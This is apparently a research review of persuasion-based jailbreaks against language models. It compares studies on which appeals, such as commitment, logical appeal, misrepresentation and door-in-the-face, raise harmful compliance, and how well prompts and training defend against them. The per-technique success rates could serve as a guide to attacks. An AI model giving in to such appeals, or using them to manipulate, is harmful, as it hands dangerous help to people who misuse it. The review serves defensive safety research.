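Training a model to refuse one kind of jailbreak can make it more vulnerable to others. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found this with a jailbreak that relies on sentence structure rather than persuasion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse immediately, using 1,000 examples from three categories of wording. They then tested it on new harmful requests in those categories and in others not included in the training data.

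Resistance improved much in only one of the three trained categories. It also improved in one untrained category but fell in most of the others. Kim and colleagues describe many of these changes as marginal, so the harm may have been small, but there was little sign that protection spread to untrained categories.

The model appears to have learned to recognize distinctive phrases rather than their harmful purpose. It missed wording that also appears in ordinary text. Training against persuasion could go wrong in the same way, because honest users often cite experts and mention deadlines. A model might learn to refuse a few phrases typical of the training prompts, then give in when someone makes the same appeal in everyday language.

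The training backfired more clearly on Qwen3 4B, where attacks succeeded more often afterward. Kim and colleagues blame a mismatch in style between the training examples, which contained flat refusals, and Qwen, which tends to reinterpret a harmful request as a safe one. If they are right, consistency training should avoid this problem, because it teaches a model to reuse its own way of declining. The model could still learn the wrong cue, though, because consistency training also takes its examples from a limited set of jailbreaks.

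This result is a reason for caution about persuasion training, but it may not predict how that training will turn out. Only a few words defined each category, so they were easy to memorize. Persuasive paraphrases vary much more, which may force a model to learn something more general. Sun and colleagues found substantial transfer between credibility, emotion and logic, though they tested this with multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues also counted any answer with a harmfulness score above zero as a successful attack, so part of the change may involve slightly harmful answers.

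### Does refusal fade with distance?

Protection might depend on how closely a new prompt resembles the training examples. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026), presented at a Sorbonne University seminar in May, describes an experiment on this idea. The experiment uses Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 80,000 jailbreak examples.

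A language model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, and similar prompts tend to have similar lists. Wang simplifies these lists and uses the distance between them to measure how different two prompts are. Wang then fine-tunes each model on subsets of the collection, drawing on 47 prompts that have many close neighbors, and tests refusal on 2,999 other prompts at various distances. The slides describe this design but give no conclusion, so the idea is still a hypothesis.

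If a model groups requests more by subject than by persuasion technique, the technique used in training will be a poor guide to which other attacks the model resists. The model might represent two requests about cigarettes similarly even if one cites a doctor and the other mentions a worried daughter, but represent two appeals to doctors very differently if one is about cigarettes and the other about tax. Training it to resist appeals to authority about cigarettes could then protect against emotional appeals about cigarettes, yet fail against appeals to authority about tax.

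Researchers could test whether distance explains the results by varying the subject and the appeal separately. They would train a model on authority appeals about one subject, then test it with authority and emotional appeals about both that subject and a new one. If distance is the explanation, the measured distances should predict refusal rates better than the names of the techniques do.

However, fading alone would not explain the results of Kim and colleagues. If protection only weakened with distance, the most distant prompts should succeed about as often as they did before training. A category that becomes more vulnerable needs another explanation, such as a learned shortcut or general damage to the model. Researchers therefore need to test distant prompts on the original model too, to tell whether training had no effect on those prompts or made the model more vulnerable to them.

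## Which appeals still work after mitigation

"After mitigation" can mean after the safety training that developers give a model before release, which all the models in these studies had. It can also mean after a developer adds a further defense, such as a warning in the system prompt, a summarizer or extra training.

Most results for individual techniques come from models tested as released, with no added defense. They show which appeals get past ordinary safety training, but an added defense might stop some appeals and miss others. Studies of added defenses usually report a single score for all techniques combined.

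### The 2024 scan of GPT-3.5

In their early scan of 40 techniques, Zeng and colleagues found that logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harm. Threats generally did poorly. GPT-3.5 was most vulnerable to requests involving fraud or illegal activity and more resistant to those involving hate, harassment or violence. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fraud is harder to define, and so harder to train a model to refuse.

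The ranking of techniques by effectiveness also changed with the kind of harm. Logical appeals, among others, worked better for unlicensed legal advice than for political campaigning, while appeals to negative emotions worked better for campaigning. If a developer had blocked only logical appeals, people could still have used emotional ones to get campaign material.

Each kind of harm had only three requests, so some of these reversals may reflect the particular requests. The overall order is more reliable because it averages over 42 requests. But one model wrote all the paraphrases, after training on three examples of each technique, all for the same harmful request. A low score for threats could therefore mean that this model wrote them badly rather than that GPT-3.5 resisted them well.

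### Seven principles on newer models

The 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues has more recent results for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how often the models complied, averaged over all three. Meincke and colleagues counted partial help as compliance, whereas Zeng and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers.

| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Increase in points | Odds ratio |
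|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |

The odds of compliance are the share of conversations in which the model complied divided by the share in which it refused. For commitment, the odds rose from 0.89 (0.47/0.53) to 4.88 (0.83/0.17), a factor of about 5.5. The odds rose from 0.30 to 0.82 for unity, a factor of 2.7, and from 0.32 to 0.45 for reciprocity, a factor of 1.4.

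Odds ratios help compare appeals whose controls start at different success rates. The control for social proof already worked 57% of the time, so persuasion could add at most 43 points, compared with 77 for unity. Scarcity added two points more than liking, but their odds ratios are about the same, because adding a few points near 50% multiplies the odds by less than adding the same number near 20%.

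Other reasonable measures give a different order. Unity nearly doubled the compliance rate, a larger relative increase than commitment produced. Social proof eliminated 44% of the refusals in its control, compared with 29% for unity. Scarcity added little, but its prompts still had a higher compliance rate than those for unity or authority. A developer deciding which prompts to block first would care about the final rate rather than the difference from the control, which would matter to a psychologist studying the principle.

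Individual tests also varied widely around these averages. Knowledge at Wharton reports one unity test on Claude Haiku 4.5 in which compliance rose from 6% to 66%, an odds ratio of about 30.

All seven principles raised average compliance, and the increase was statistically significant for each principle overall and in 19 of the 21 pairings of model and principle. This is good evidence that ordinary safety training had not fully neutralized any of them.

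### How wording changes the order

Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because the effects depended heavily on wording. The order changed between their 2025 pilot with GPT-4o mini and their 2026 study. When they asked the model to insult the user in the pilot, scarcity raised compliance from 13% to 85%, the second-largest increase, behind commitment. Social proof had the smallest effect, raising compliance from 90% to 96%. In the 2026 study, scarcity ranked fifth and social proof third.

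The model and the request also changed between the studies, so wording is only one possible reason, but it did change a lot. The later study used a less obvious time limit, and its social proof prompts referred to students, while the pilot's described what other language models had done. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that models were more likely to comply when a prompt cited a survey of people, but that citing a survey of AIs had no effect. If so, "social proof" covers at least two appeals that a defense might need to handle differently.

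The two studies agreed more on commitment, which had the largest effect in both, and reciprocity, which was near the bottom in both. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, also found reciprocity weakest overall across six open models, although scarcity was strongest and the order varied by model. They did not use the controls that may have hidden reciprocity's effect in the studies by Meincke and colleagues, so their result makes it more likely that reciprocity really is a weak appeal.

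### Reasons, authority and emotion

Tan and colleagues compared six techniques using multiple-choice questions instead of harmful requests. The table shows how often three turns of misleading persuasion made a model give up a correct answer, before the researchers did any training of their own. The closed models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the open ones are seven smaller models.

| Appeal | Closed models | Open models |
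|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 32.2% | 76.0% |
| Evidence-based persuasion | 40.9% | 74.0% |
| Logical appeal | 40.3% | 73.4% |
| Authority endorsement | 40.2% | 76.0% |
| Expert endorsement | 38.3% | 74.6% |
| Negative emotional appeal | 34.7% | 65.9% |
| Positive emotional appeal | 34.1% | 65.8% |

On the closed models, appeals to evidence, logic and authority each did about eight or nine points better than repetition, while emotional appeals did only two or three points better. On the open models, no appeal beat repetition, and emotional appeals did about ten points worse than it. Tan and colleagues suggest that smaller models process elaborate appeals poorly. An emotional plea may also seem out of place when the question is factual.

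These rates don't show that emotional appeals are harmless in jailbreaks, because the rates combine knowledge and safety questions, and models gave up correct knowledge answers much more often (79% on average, compared with 52% for safety). The results for emotion may therefore depend mostly on questions about subjects such as law or physics. In the GPT-3.5 scan, which measured whether the model gave harmful help, negative emotional appeals did relatively well for political campaigning.

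The appeals that were best at misleading the closed models were also best at correcting them. Evidence got these models to fix 85.8% of their wrong answers, compared with 78.1% for repetition. A defense that taught a model to discount evidence would therefore also make it harder to correct.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested five ways of pressing a model to depart from medical guidelines in simulated emergency consultations. They succeeded between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time, and no two differed significantly. These similar averages don't support the paper's inference that a model vulnerable to one kind of pressure is generally vulnerable to all of them, because the averages could also be similar if half the models gave in only to citations and the other half only to emotion. The confidence intervals were also about 11 points wide, so the test could have missed moderate differences.

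### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique depends on an initial refusal. A friend might ask a smoker to quit for good tonight and, if the smoker refuses, ask them to skip tomorrow's first cigarette. In the original experiment, published in 1975, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request.

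Zeng and colleagues included this technique in their scan, but they put it all in a single message, so the model had no chance to refuse partway through. The technique ranked near the bottom.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the full sequence on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main test used 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of real institution. The larger version of each request asked the model to rank every such institution, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. The smaller version asked for a single pick. Each model received each request ten times per condition, and an answer counted as compliance only if two judge models agreed.

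Claude Opus 5 gave its opinion 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger request. Three other Claude models also complied more often. Of the nine models, three complied less often and two showed no clear change. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among those that complied less, falling from 24.7% to 1.7%. The average increase of about five percentage points describes most of the models poorly.

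Jordan also had the model answer a harmless question on the same topic before the main request. This lowered compliance with that request on all nine models, by about 18 points on average. The result helps in interpreting the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues, where the commitment prompt had an extra exchange that its control lacked. If an extra exchange tends to lower compliance, a longer conversation alone probably doesn't explain why commitment worked so well.

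Both studies used the same version of GPT-5 mini, which makes the comparison more informative. Commitment raised its compliance from 32.7% to 65.8% in the study by Meincke and colleagues. In Jordan's test, the harmless question lowered its compliance from 46.0% to 11.5%, and door-in-the-face had no significant effect. But the tasks differed, and the related material in the commitment prompt may still have helped raise compliance.

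Another control opened with a large request on an unrelated topic. Opening with a related one instead led to more compliance on all nine models, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Retreating from a related request therefore seems to raise compliance somewhat on every model, but on some models the earlier refusal lowers compliance more than the retreat raises it.

These results don't show that door-in-the-face works as a jailbreak. Jordan repeated the test on six models, using benchmark requests that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. No model complied significantly more often with the technique, and Claude Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. The requests came only from the harmless and controversial parts of the benchmarks, not the most harmful part.

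Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or text to send, but the opinion requests did not. Jordan had a model rewrite 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them in all four attempts. If the rewriting had made no difference, they would have answered about 29 in all four attempts.

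Persuasion techniques may also differ in success because persuasive paraphrases often soften the request. If a writer softens it more when making a logical appeal than when making a threat, logical appeals will do better even if the logic has no effect. A fair comparison would keep the requested material the same and change only the appeal.

### Results with an added defense

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) report some of the missing results for individual techniques in *PsychoSafe*, although they were trying to make refusals more supportive, not to stop persuasion. They gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a system prompt with instructions for declining requests in five areas, including self-harm, weapons and violence, and for directing users to help. They also trained a version of the model on 7,019 examples of such refusals.

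Barmina and colleagues tested both defenses on *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a collection of 440 unsafe requests with several rewordings of each. Five of the rewordings use techniques from the list by Zeng and colleagues: logical appeal, evidence-based persuasion, authority endorsement, expert endorsement and misrepresentation. Barmina and colleagues removed 37 requests that also appeared in their training data, leaving 403. The table shows how often the judge model labeled Qwen's responses as complying with the request.

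| Request | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 17.1% | 13.6% | 20% |
| Logical appeal | 59.3% | 46.2% | 22% |
| Misrepresentation | 49.4% | 42.4% | 14% |
| Evidence-based persuasion | 45.2% | 35.0% | 23% |

With the safety prompt, all three techniques still worked much better than the plain request. Without the prompt, a logical appeal was about 3.5 times as likely to succeed as the plain request, and adding the prompt only lowered that to 3.4 times. The prompt made the model somewhat more careful overall but gave it almost no additional resistance to persuasion in particular.

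Without the safety prompt, authority endorsement succeeded 41.4% of the time and expert endorsement 30.8%. Barmina and colleagues say the three techniques in the table had the largest drops, which implies that authority endorsement still worked more than 34% of the time with the prompt.

Across all 19 rewordings, including slang, ciphers and translations, the safety prompt lowered average compliance from 25.4% to 19.0%. A generic prompt describing a helpful assistant left it at 25.4%, so the content of the safety prompt made the difference. But the safety prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 13.2% to 24.0%, a large increase in exchange for removing about a fifth of the successful appeals.

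Misrepresentation may have held up best because the safety prompt told the model to answer educational and research questions about the sensitive topics. A user who falsely claims to be a researcher could exploit that exception. Barmina and colleagues did not test this explanation. With about 400 requests per technique, the gap between 14% and 23% could also be due to chance. The prompt was written for only five areas, while *SORRY-Bench* covers 44 kinds of risk, so a prompt aimed at harmful requests in general might have done better.

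By contrast, the trained model complied with almost no requests, whichever technique they used. The judge recorded nine cases of compliance in 22,971 tests of reworded requests, and on inspection none of the nine contained meaningful harmful help. Since the training was not aimed at persuasion, this looks like excellent transfer across techniques.

However, the trained model refused only 17% of XSTest's unsafe requests, down from 59% before training. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Barmina and colleagues think it treated the unsafe XSTest requests as outside the five areas it had been trained on. That doesn't fully explain why it refused nearly everything in *SORRY-Bench*, which also goes well beyond those areas. The model may have learned to react to something else about the requests, such as their format or style. Until researchers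 find out what it learned, the near-zero rates are weak evidence that persuasion has stopped working on it.

### Where the results can be compared

The results for logical appeal come closest to holding across studies. The technique was among the strongest on GPT-3.5 and the strongest of the five on Qwen3.5, a model from a different developer released years later. It also stayed ahead of misrepresentation and evidence when Barmina and colleagues added the safety prompt, although its lead over misrepresentation was small enough to be chance. Both studies defined logical appeal the same way and measured harmful help, but neither had a matched control, so the advantage could come from softer requests instead of logic.

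Studies that use the same labels for appeals can still rank them differently. Evidence-based persuasion beat expert endorsement by 14 points on Qwen3.5, while *IndicSafeEval* reports the opposite for most of its models and languages. A developer therefore can't safely use one study's ranking to decide which appeals to leave out of a defense.

Logical appeals, misrepresentation and evidence clearly still worked with this safety prompt, but the five techniques in *SORRY-Bench* don't include emotional appeals, favors, deadlines, social proof or shared identity. The benchmark also puts each persuasive rewording in a single message, so it can't test commitment as Meincke and colleagues did. Commitment had the largest effect on released models, and testing it against an added defense would require whole conversations.

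## Why model families differ

The same persuasion techniques work far better on some models than on others. In early 2024, Zeng and colleagues made up to three passes through the 40 techniques and got harmful answers to 68% of their requests from Llama 2, 86% from GPT-3.5 and 88% from GPT-4. None of the 50 requests succeeded on either of the two Claude models.

By 2026 the contrast looked much weaker. Every principle that Meincke and colleagues tested raised compliance on all three companies' models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Knowledge at Wharton describes a unity test in which Haiku's compliance rose from 6% to 66%, but that result covers only one substance and one pair of prompts.

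The 2024 and 2026 studies tested persuasion under different conditions, so their results don't show that Claude lost an immunity it once had. The 2026 study used requests that models sometimes granted even without persuasion, and it counted partial help, so an effect was easier to detect. The 2024 study used requests that models reliably refused when asked plainly, though it gave the attacker up to 120 attempts per request.

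The 2024 attack may also have suited some models better than others. The model that wrote the paraphrases had learned from examples that worked on GPT-3.5, which could have made it less effective against Claude. But it had no examples from Llama 2 either, and it still succeeded against that model most of the time.

### How much a family shares

*SycoEval-EM* has the widest comparison of recent models, with 19 tested in October 2025. Each model played a doctor whose instructions included the relevant medical guidelines. Over ten exchanges, a simulated patient pressed it for an opioid, an antibiotic or a brain scan that the guidelines advised against. The table shows how often each model gave in across 75 conversations.

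| Developer | Models tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 0% | 1.3% |
| xAI | 3 | 0% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 9.3% | 64.0% |
| Google | 3 | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| Moonshot | 1 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Z.AI | 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Meta | 1 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Mistral | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Knowing the developer helps predict how a model from Anthropic or xAI will behave, since each developer's models all behaved alike, but it helps little with a model from OpenAI or Google. Even a family that is consistent on one kind of test may not be on another. In Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment, the four models that gave opinions more often after refusing a larger request were all Claude models.

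### Training method

Zeng and colleagues suggested that Claude's resistance might come from reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than a person, judges which of two answers is better, and the judgments guide further training. People tend to reward polite and accommodating answers, so using a model that applies written principles instead of human judges might remove some of the pressure to give in.

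It's reasonable to guess that training with AI feedback made the Claude models more resistant, but the study didn't test this. The Claude models also differed from the others in their data, size and other choices Anthropic made. Their protection wasn't specific to persuasion, because they resisted other attacks too. PAIR, in which a model keeps revising its prompt, succeeded on 4% of requests to each Claude model, and near-gibberish text succeeded on 0% for one and 4% for the other. A proper test would train one copy of a base model with human feedback and another with AI feedback, then try the same requests on both.

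Vicuna and Llama 2 come closer to such a comparison. Vicuna's developers trained a Llama model on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, whereas Meta gave Llama 2 extensive safety training. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tested both on 520 harmful requests, first plainly and then with one paraphrase for each of Cialdini's seven principles. The plain requests worked 19.4% of the time on Vicuna and 1.5% on Llama 2. At least one paraphrase worked for 71.7% of the requests on Vicuna and 27.7% on Llama 2.

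This fits the idea that later training largely determines how often a model complies. But the two models may not share exactly the same base, and Llama 2's lower rate could again reflect stronger refusals in general. Even after safety training, Llama 2 complied with persuasive requests much more often than with plain ones.

### Capability

A more capable model may be easier to persuade because it follows arguments better. Zeng and colleagues proposed this explanation because GPT-4 was jailbroken sooner than GPT-3.5. But after three trials the two models' rates, 86% and 88%, differed by only one request out of 50, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 had the higher rate. Greater capability could also make a model harder to persuade, by helping it recognize the real purpose of a softly worded request.

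Later results are mixed on whether more capable models resist persuasion better. In *SycoEval-EM*, GPT-5 gave in 17.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5 mini 46.7%, which suggests that capability helps. But the still smaller GPT-5 nano gave in less often than GPT-5 mini (30.7%), and GPT-4.1 nano, an older small model, gave in only 9.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in more often than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.7% against 36.0%).

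Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to argue two sizes of Qwen 2.5 out of correct yes-or-no answers. They measured robustness as the percentage of questions on which persuasion did not overturn a correct answer within four turns. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3% and the 72-billion-parameter model 32.5%. They took this as evidence that larger models can become more agreeable.

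Most of that gap comes from one of the three sets of questions, which asked whether a statement was hateful. The small model scored 61.1% on that set and the large one 19.6%. The small model also scored higher on medical questions, 28.8% to 17.2%, but the large one scored slightly higher on general knowledge, 60.7% to 57.9%. Whether the larger model was easier to persuade therefore depended on the subject.

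In *IndicSafeEval*, persuasive prompts about physical harm succeeded 46.8% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with an average of about 72% on five smaller models. This comparison covers only one large model and one category of harm, so it doesn't establish that larger models generally resist persuasion better.

### Language proficiency

A model can also seem safe because it is bad at the prompt's language. *IndicSafeEval*, from September 2026, tests this by translating persuasive prompts from English into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and a 4 or 5 counted as a successful jailbreak. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and for Nanda, a Llama-based model trained mainly on Hindi and English.

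| Model and language | Success | Refusal (1) | Cautious or vague (2) | Partial (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hindi | 71.6% | 15.3% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Punjabi | 65.1% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 24.6% |
| Nanda, Hindi | 68.3% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Nanda, Marathi | 37.7% | 26.0% | 21.2% | 15.1% |
| Nanda, Bengali | 26.1% | 59.5% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| Nanda, Punjabi | 23.2% | 55.0% | 14.8% | 6.9% |

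Llama's results fit the explanation well. Its success rate was lower in Punjabi than in Hindi, but it also refused far less often in Punjabi. The lower success rate came from partial answers, as one would expect from a model that complied but couldn't write Punjabi well. Nanda's vague answers in Marathi look similar.

Poor fluency explains Nanda's results in Bengali and Punjabi less well, because the model refused more than half the time in those languages. Fluency could still be involved if Nanda gives a stock refusal when it doesn't fully understand a message. Testing the model on harmless requests in the same languages would help to settle this. If it refused those too, the low attack success rates would have little to do with recognizing harm.

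A small experiment supports the fluency explanation more directly. When the researchers told a model to respond in English to Punjabi requests about illegal activity, the average jailbreak success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. The prompts were the same, so the model had evidently understood many requests that it had not answered fully in Punjabi. But the instruction said the model "must always respond" in English, which could also have made it less willing to refuse.

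Fluency can't fully explain the differences in success rates, because safety training tends to be strongest in the languages a model handles best. Averaged over the five models, persuasion succeeded 66.2% of the time in English and 72.3% in Hindi, although most of these models are presumably more fluent in English. On GPT-4o mini, which the researchers tested only on physical harm, persuasion succeeded least often in Hindi (34.8%) and more than half the time in Bengali and Punjabi. Developers therefore can't assume that success rates will be lowest in the languages a model handles worst.

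### The kind of request

Models also differ in which requests they refuse. In *SycoEval-EM*, GPT-5 gave in during 17.3% of conversations, all of them about brain scans. It ordered the scan in 13 of 25 such conversations and never prescribed the opioid or the antibiotic. GPT-5 mini gave in most often on the opioid (56%) and least often on the antibiotic (32%). GPT-5 would have tied with the best models on a test of opioids alone, and with GPT-5 mini on a test of brain scans alone.

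Across all 19 models, patients got the opioid 27.2% of the time, the antibiotic 37.9% and the scan 44.0%. The researchers suggest that models, like doctors, take vivid dangers such as overdose more seriously than diffuse ones such as unnecessary radiation. This explanation would also fit *IndicSafeEval*, where persuasion succeeded in 39% to 50% of attempts on hate speech, depending on the language, and in 65% to 82% on high-risk government decisions. But neither study varied how obvious the harm was while keeping the subject the same.

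How often a model complies with the plain request also affects how much persuasion can add. In the four Indian languages, persuasion raised the success rate by 39.1 points on Qwen3 8B, 31.6 on Gemma 3 4B and 11.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's smaller gain may partly reflect its higher starting point. Its average success rate of 69% with persuasion implies that plain requests already worked about 58% of the time, compared with about 39% for Qwen and 42% for Gemma.

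The researchers attribute Llama's small increase to this high starting point, which left less room for an increase. But Llama could still have risen by 42 points, and persuasion produced only about a quarter of that possible increase, compared with 64% for Qwen and 55% for Gemma. So Llama seems to have responded less to persuasion. It also helped much more often without persuasion, which matters more for preventing harm.

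### New versions and new instructions

A single release can make a model family's reputation outdated. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models directly to write persuasive material on subjects such as radicalization. They found that recent GPT and Claude models had improved to almost no compliance on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The study didn't try to persuade the models to comply, so it doesn't measure their resistance to persuasion-based jailbreaks. But it does show that compliance without a jailbreak, the baseline for a jailbreak test, can rise at one company while it falls at another.

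The system prompt can matter as much as the version. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts of the kind businesses use, covering tone, role, safety rules and the like. The success rate on more than 2,600 test prompts, most of them jailbreak attempts, ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% depending on the system prompt, although the model's weights were the same throughout. They counted any answer of at least ten characters without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some of these answers were probably harmless. Even so, someone comparing two companies' chatbots could easily mistake a difference in their instructions for a difference between the models.

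### Does the technique or the model matter more?

In *SycoEval-EM*, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of tactic. The average success rates of the five tactics were within about four percentage points of one another, while the rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between scenarios, which model played the doctor explained about 64% of the remaining variation.

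This analysis assumed that each tactic had the same effect on every model, so it couldn't show whether models had different weaknesses. There is also too little data to check each model separately. Each pairing of model and tactic had only 15 conversations, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 25 points in either direction.

Whether the model or the technique matters more also depends on which models are compared. In the Hindi part of *IndicSafeEval*, the average attack success rate varied by 15 points between techniques and 10 between models. In Punjabi, it varied by 11 points between techniques and 50 between models, because one model, Nanda, had a very low rate. A study that includes one very resistant model will tend to find that the choice of model matters most, even if the other models behave alike.

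Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam proposed that each model has a "persuasive fingerprint", a ranking of the seven principles by how well they work on it. To find a model's ranking, they had another model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful information it contained, then averaged the scores for each principle.

| Model | Principles from strongest to weakest |
|---|---|
| Vicuna | Scarcity, social proof, authority, unity, liking, commitment, reciprocity |
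| Llama 2 | Scarcity, social proof, authority, unity, commitment, liking, reciprocity |
| Llama 3 | Scarcity, social proof, unity, liking, reciprocity, commitment, authority |
| Gemma 3 | Authority, social proof, scarcity, unity, liking, commitment, reciprocity |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Unity, authority, scarcity, social proof, liking, commitment, reciprocity |
| Phi-4 | Authority, unity, liking, social proof, commitment, scarcity, reciprocity |

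The appeals rank in the same order of success on Vicuna and Llama 2, except for one swap between neighbors, even though they succeeded far more often on Vicuna. The order may come from a model's pretraining text, with safety training then lowering the success of every appeal without changing the order much. If so, a defense tuned on one model might work on other models built on the same base. But this is a single pair, and authority ranks third on Llama 2 and last on Llama 3.

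These rankings may not be stable. The study has no significance tests for them, and Llama 2's answers averaged only 0.07 on the scale, so very small differences separate its principles. The rankings also have a lot in common. Reciprocity comes last for five of the six models, and commitment comes fifth or sixth for all of them, probably because a single message can't set up a real earlier commitment. Researchers could check whether the rest of each model's ranking holds by having a different model write new paraphrases.

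Huang and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and specific weaknesses in their yes-or-no test. A system prompt that gave the model low self-esteem cut GPT-4o mini's robustness by 19 points on average. But adding a claim of authority to the appeals raised Mistral 7B's robustness on the hate speech questions from 45.5% to 75.4%. Across the six models, they counted 2,788 cases in which a model lost a question under all seven versions of the test and only 389 in which it lost under just one, so most failures didn't depend on a particular addition. However, the seven versions shared the same underlying arguments, which would make the failures overlap anyway.

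### The same training on six models

If models have different weaknesses, the same defense may not work equally well on all of them. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving six models the same kind of training against persuasion.

They used questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, and kept only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. Over four turns, they argued for the wrong answer using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. Some versions added statistics or a claim of authority or shared identity, made the appeal more polite, or used a system prompt to make the model less sure of itself or more biased toward its existing beliefs. After each turn, they asked the question again separately to catch models that objected politely but still changed their answer.

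For each model, the researchers collected 500 cases in which persuasion had worked. They used 400 to train the model to identify the tactic and keep its correct answer, and saved the other 100 for testing. They also tried a system prompt that told untrained models to keep correct answers "even when presented with persuasive arguments". The table shows robustness averaged over all the questions and appeals.

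| Model | No defense | Prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Training made GPT-4o mini almost impossible to mislead but barely helped the two Llama models, even though they were trained on their own failures. A one-line instruction worked better than training on both Llama models and about as well on the smaller Qwen model.

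GPT-4o mini went through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, while the open models used QLoRA, which compresses a model and trains only a small set of added weights. OpenAI's service may change a model more effectively. That could explain GPT-4o mini's lead, but not the differences among the open models, since Llama 3.3 70B ended at 13.7% and Mistral at 79.3% with the same method.

The prompt gives a cleaner comparison than the training, because every model got the same instruction and none had any extra training. It prevented 87% of the successful attempts on GPT-4o mini, 30% on Llama 3.3 70B and 4% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The same defense therefore helped some models much more than others, regardless of how the training results are interpreted. On GPT-4o mini, the prompt achieved most of the possible reduction, and training added only 3.6 points.

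Some of the figures are uncertain. Results in the paper's appendix imply that Mistral started at about 49%, so training may have added 30 points rather than 44. Huang and colleagues tested the trained version of Qwen 2.5 72B only on the basic appeals, without the additions. Selecting questions that GPT-4o answered with high confidence may also have favored GPT-4o mini, which comes from the same developer.

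The gains from training also held up less well in Mistral than in GPT-4o mini when the models had to state their confidence with each answer. Mistral's robustness after training fell to 51.2%, below the 71.1% it reached with the prompt, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 98.7%. With no defense in place, asking for a confidence score had made Mistral harder to persuade on facts and medicine but GPT-4o mini easier to persuade, although psychologists have found that stating an attitude tends to strengthen it in people.

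Like the DuET-PD training by Tan and colleagues, this experiment tests whether models keep correct answers, not whether they refuse harmful requests. Its training mixed all the appeals, so no technique was held out for testing. Unlike DuET-PD, it included no attempts to correct a model that was wrong, so a model that had learned to ignore every argument would score 100%. It's therefore unclear how much GPT-4o mini's 98.6% reflects judgment.

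### Borrowing a defense from a similar model

Developers who can't test every model might look for one that behaves similarly and copy its defense. Helm and colleagues tried this with 79 models from 24 providers. They sent each model the same prompts, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used the distances between the models' answers to place similar models close together on a map.

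One method predicted how easy a new model is to jailbreak by averaging the rates of its five nearest neighbors on a map of models and combining that average with the new model's own results on a few test prompts. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, it scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25. Harmless prompts were about as useful for placing models on the map as a typical category of harmful ones.

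Predicting that a new model would match its provider's average was less accurate than using the combined method with five test prompts. A developer choosing between two models would therefore learn more from a few tests than from knowing which company made each model.

Helm and colleagues tested a defense that places an example of a refused attack before the user's message. They chose the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models, then tried those choices on other models. Examples chosen for another model from the same provider did not do better than examples chosen for a random model by a statistically significant amount. Examples from the nearest model on the map cut attack success by 2 points more than examples from the same provider. The median advantage was 7.5 points on targets where the nearest model was the better source, and 1.4 points on targets where the same provider was. Copying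 from three well-chosen models gave most of the benefit of having all 23 available.

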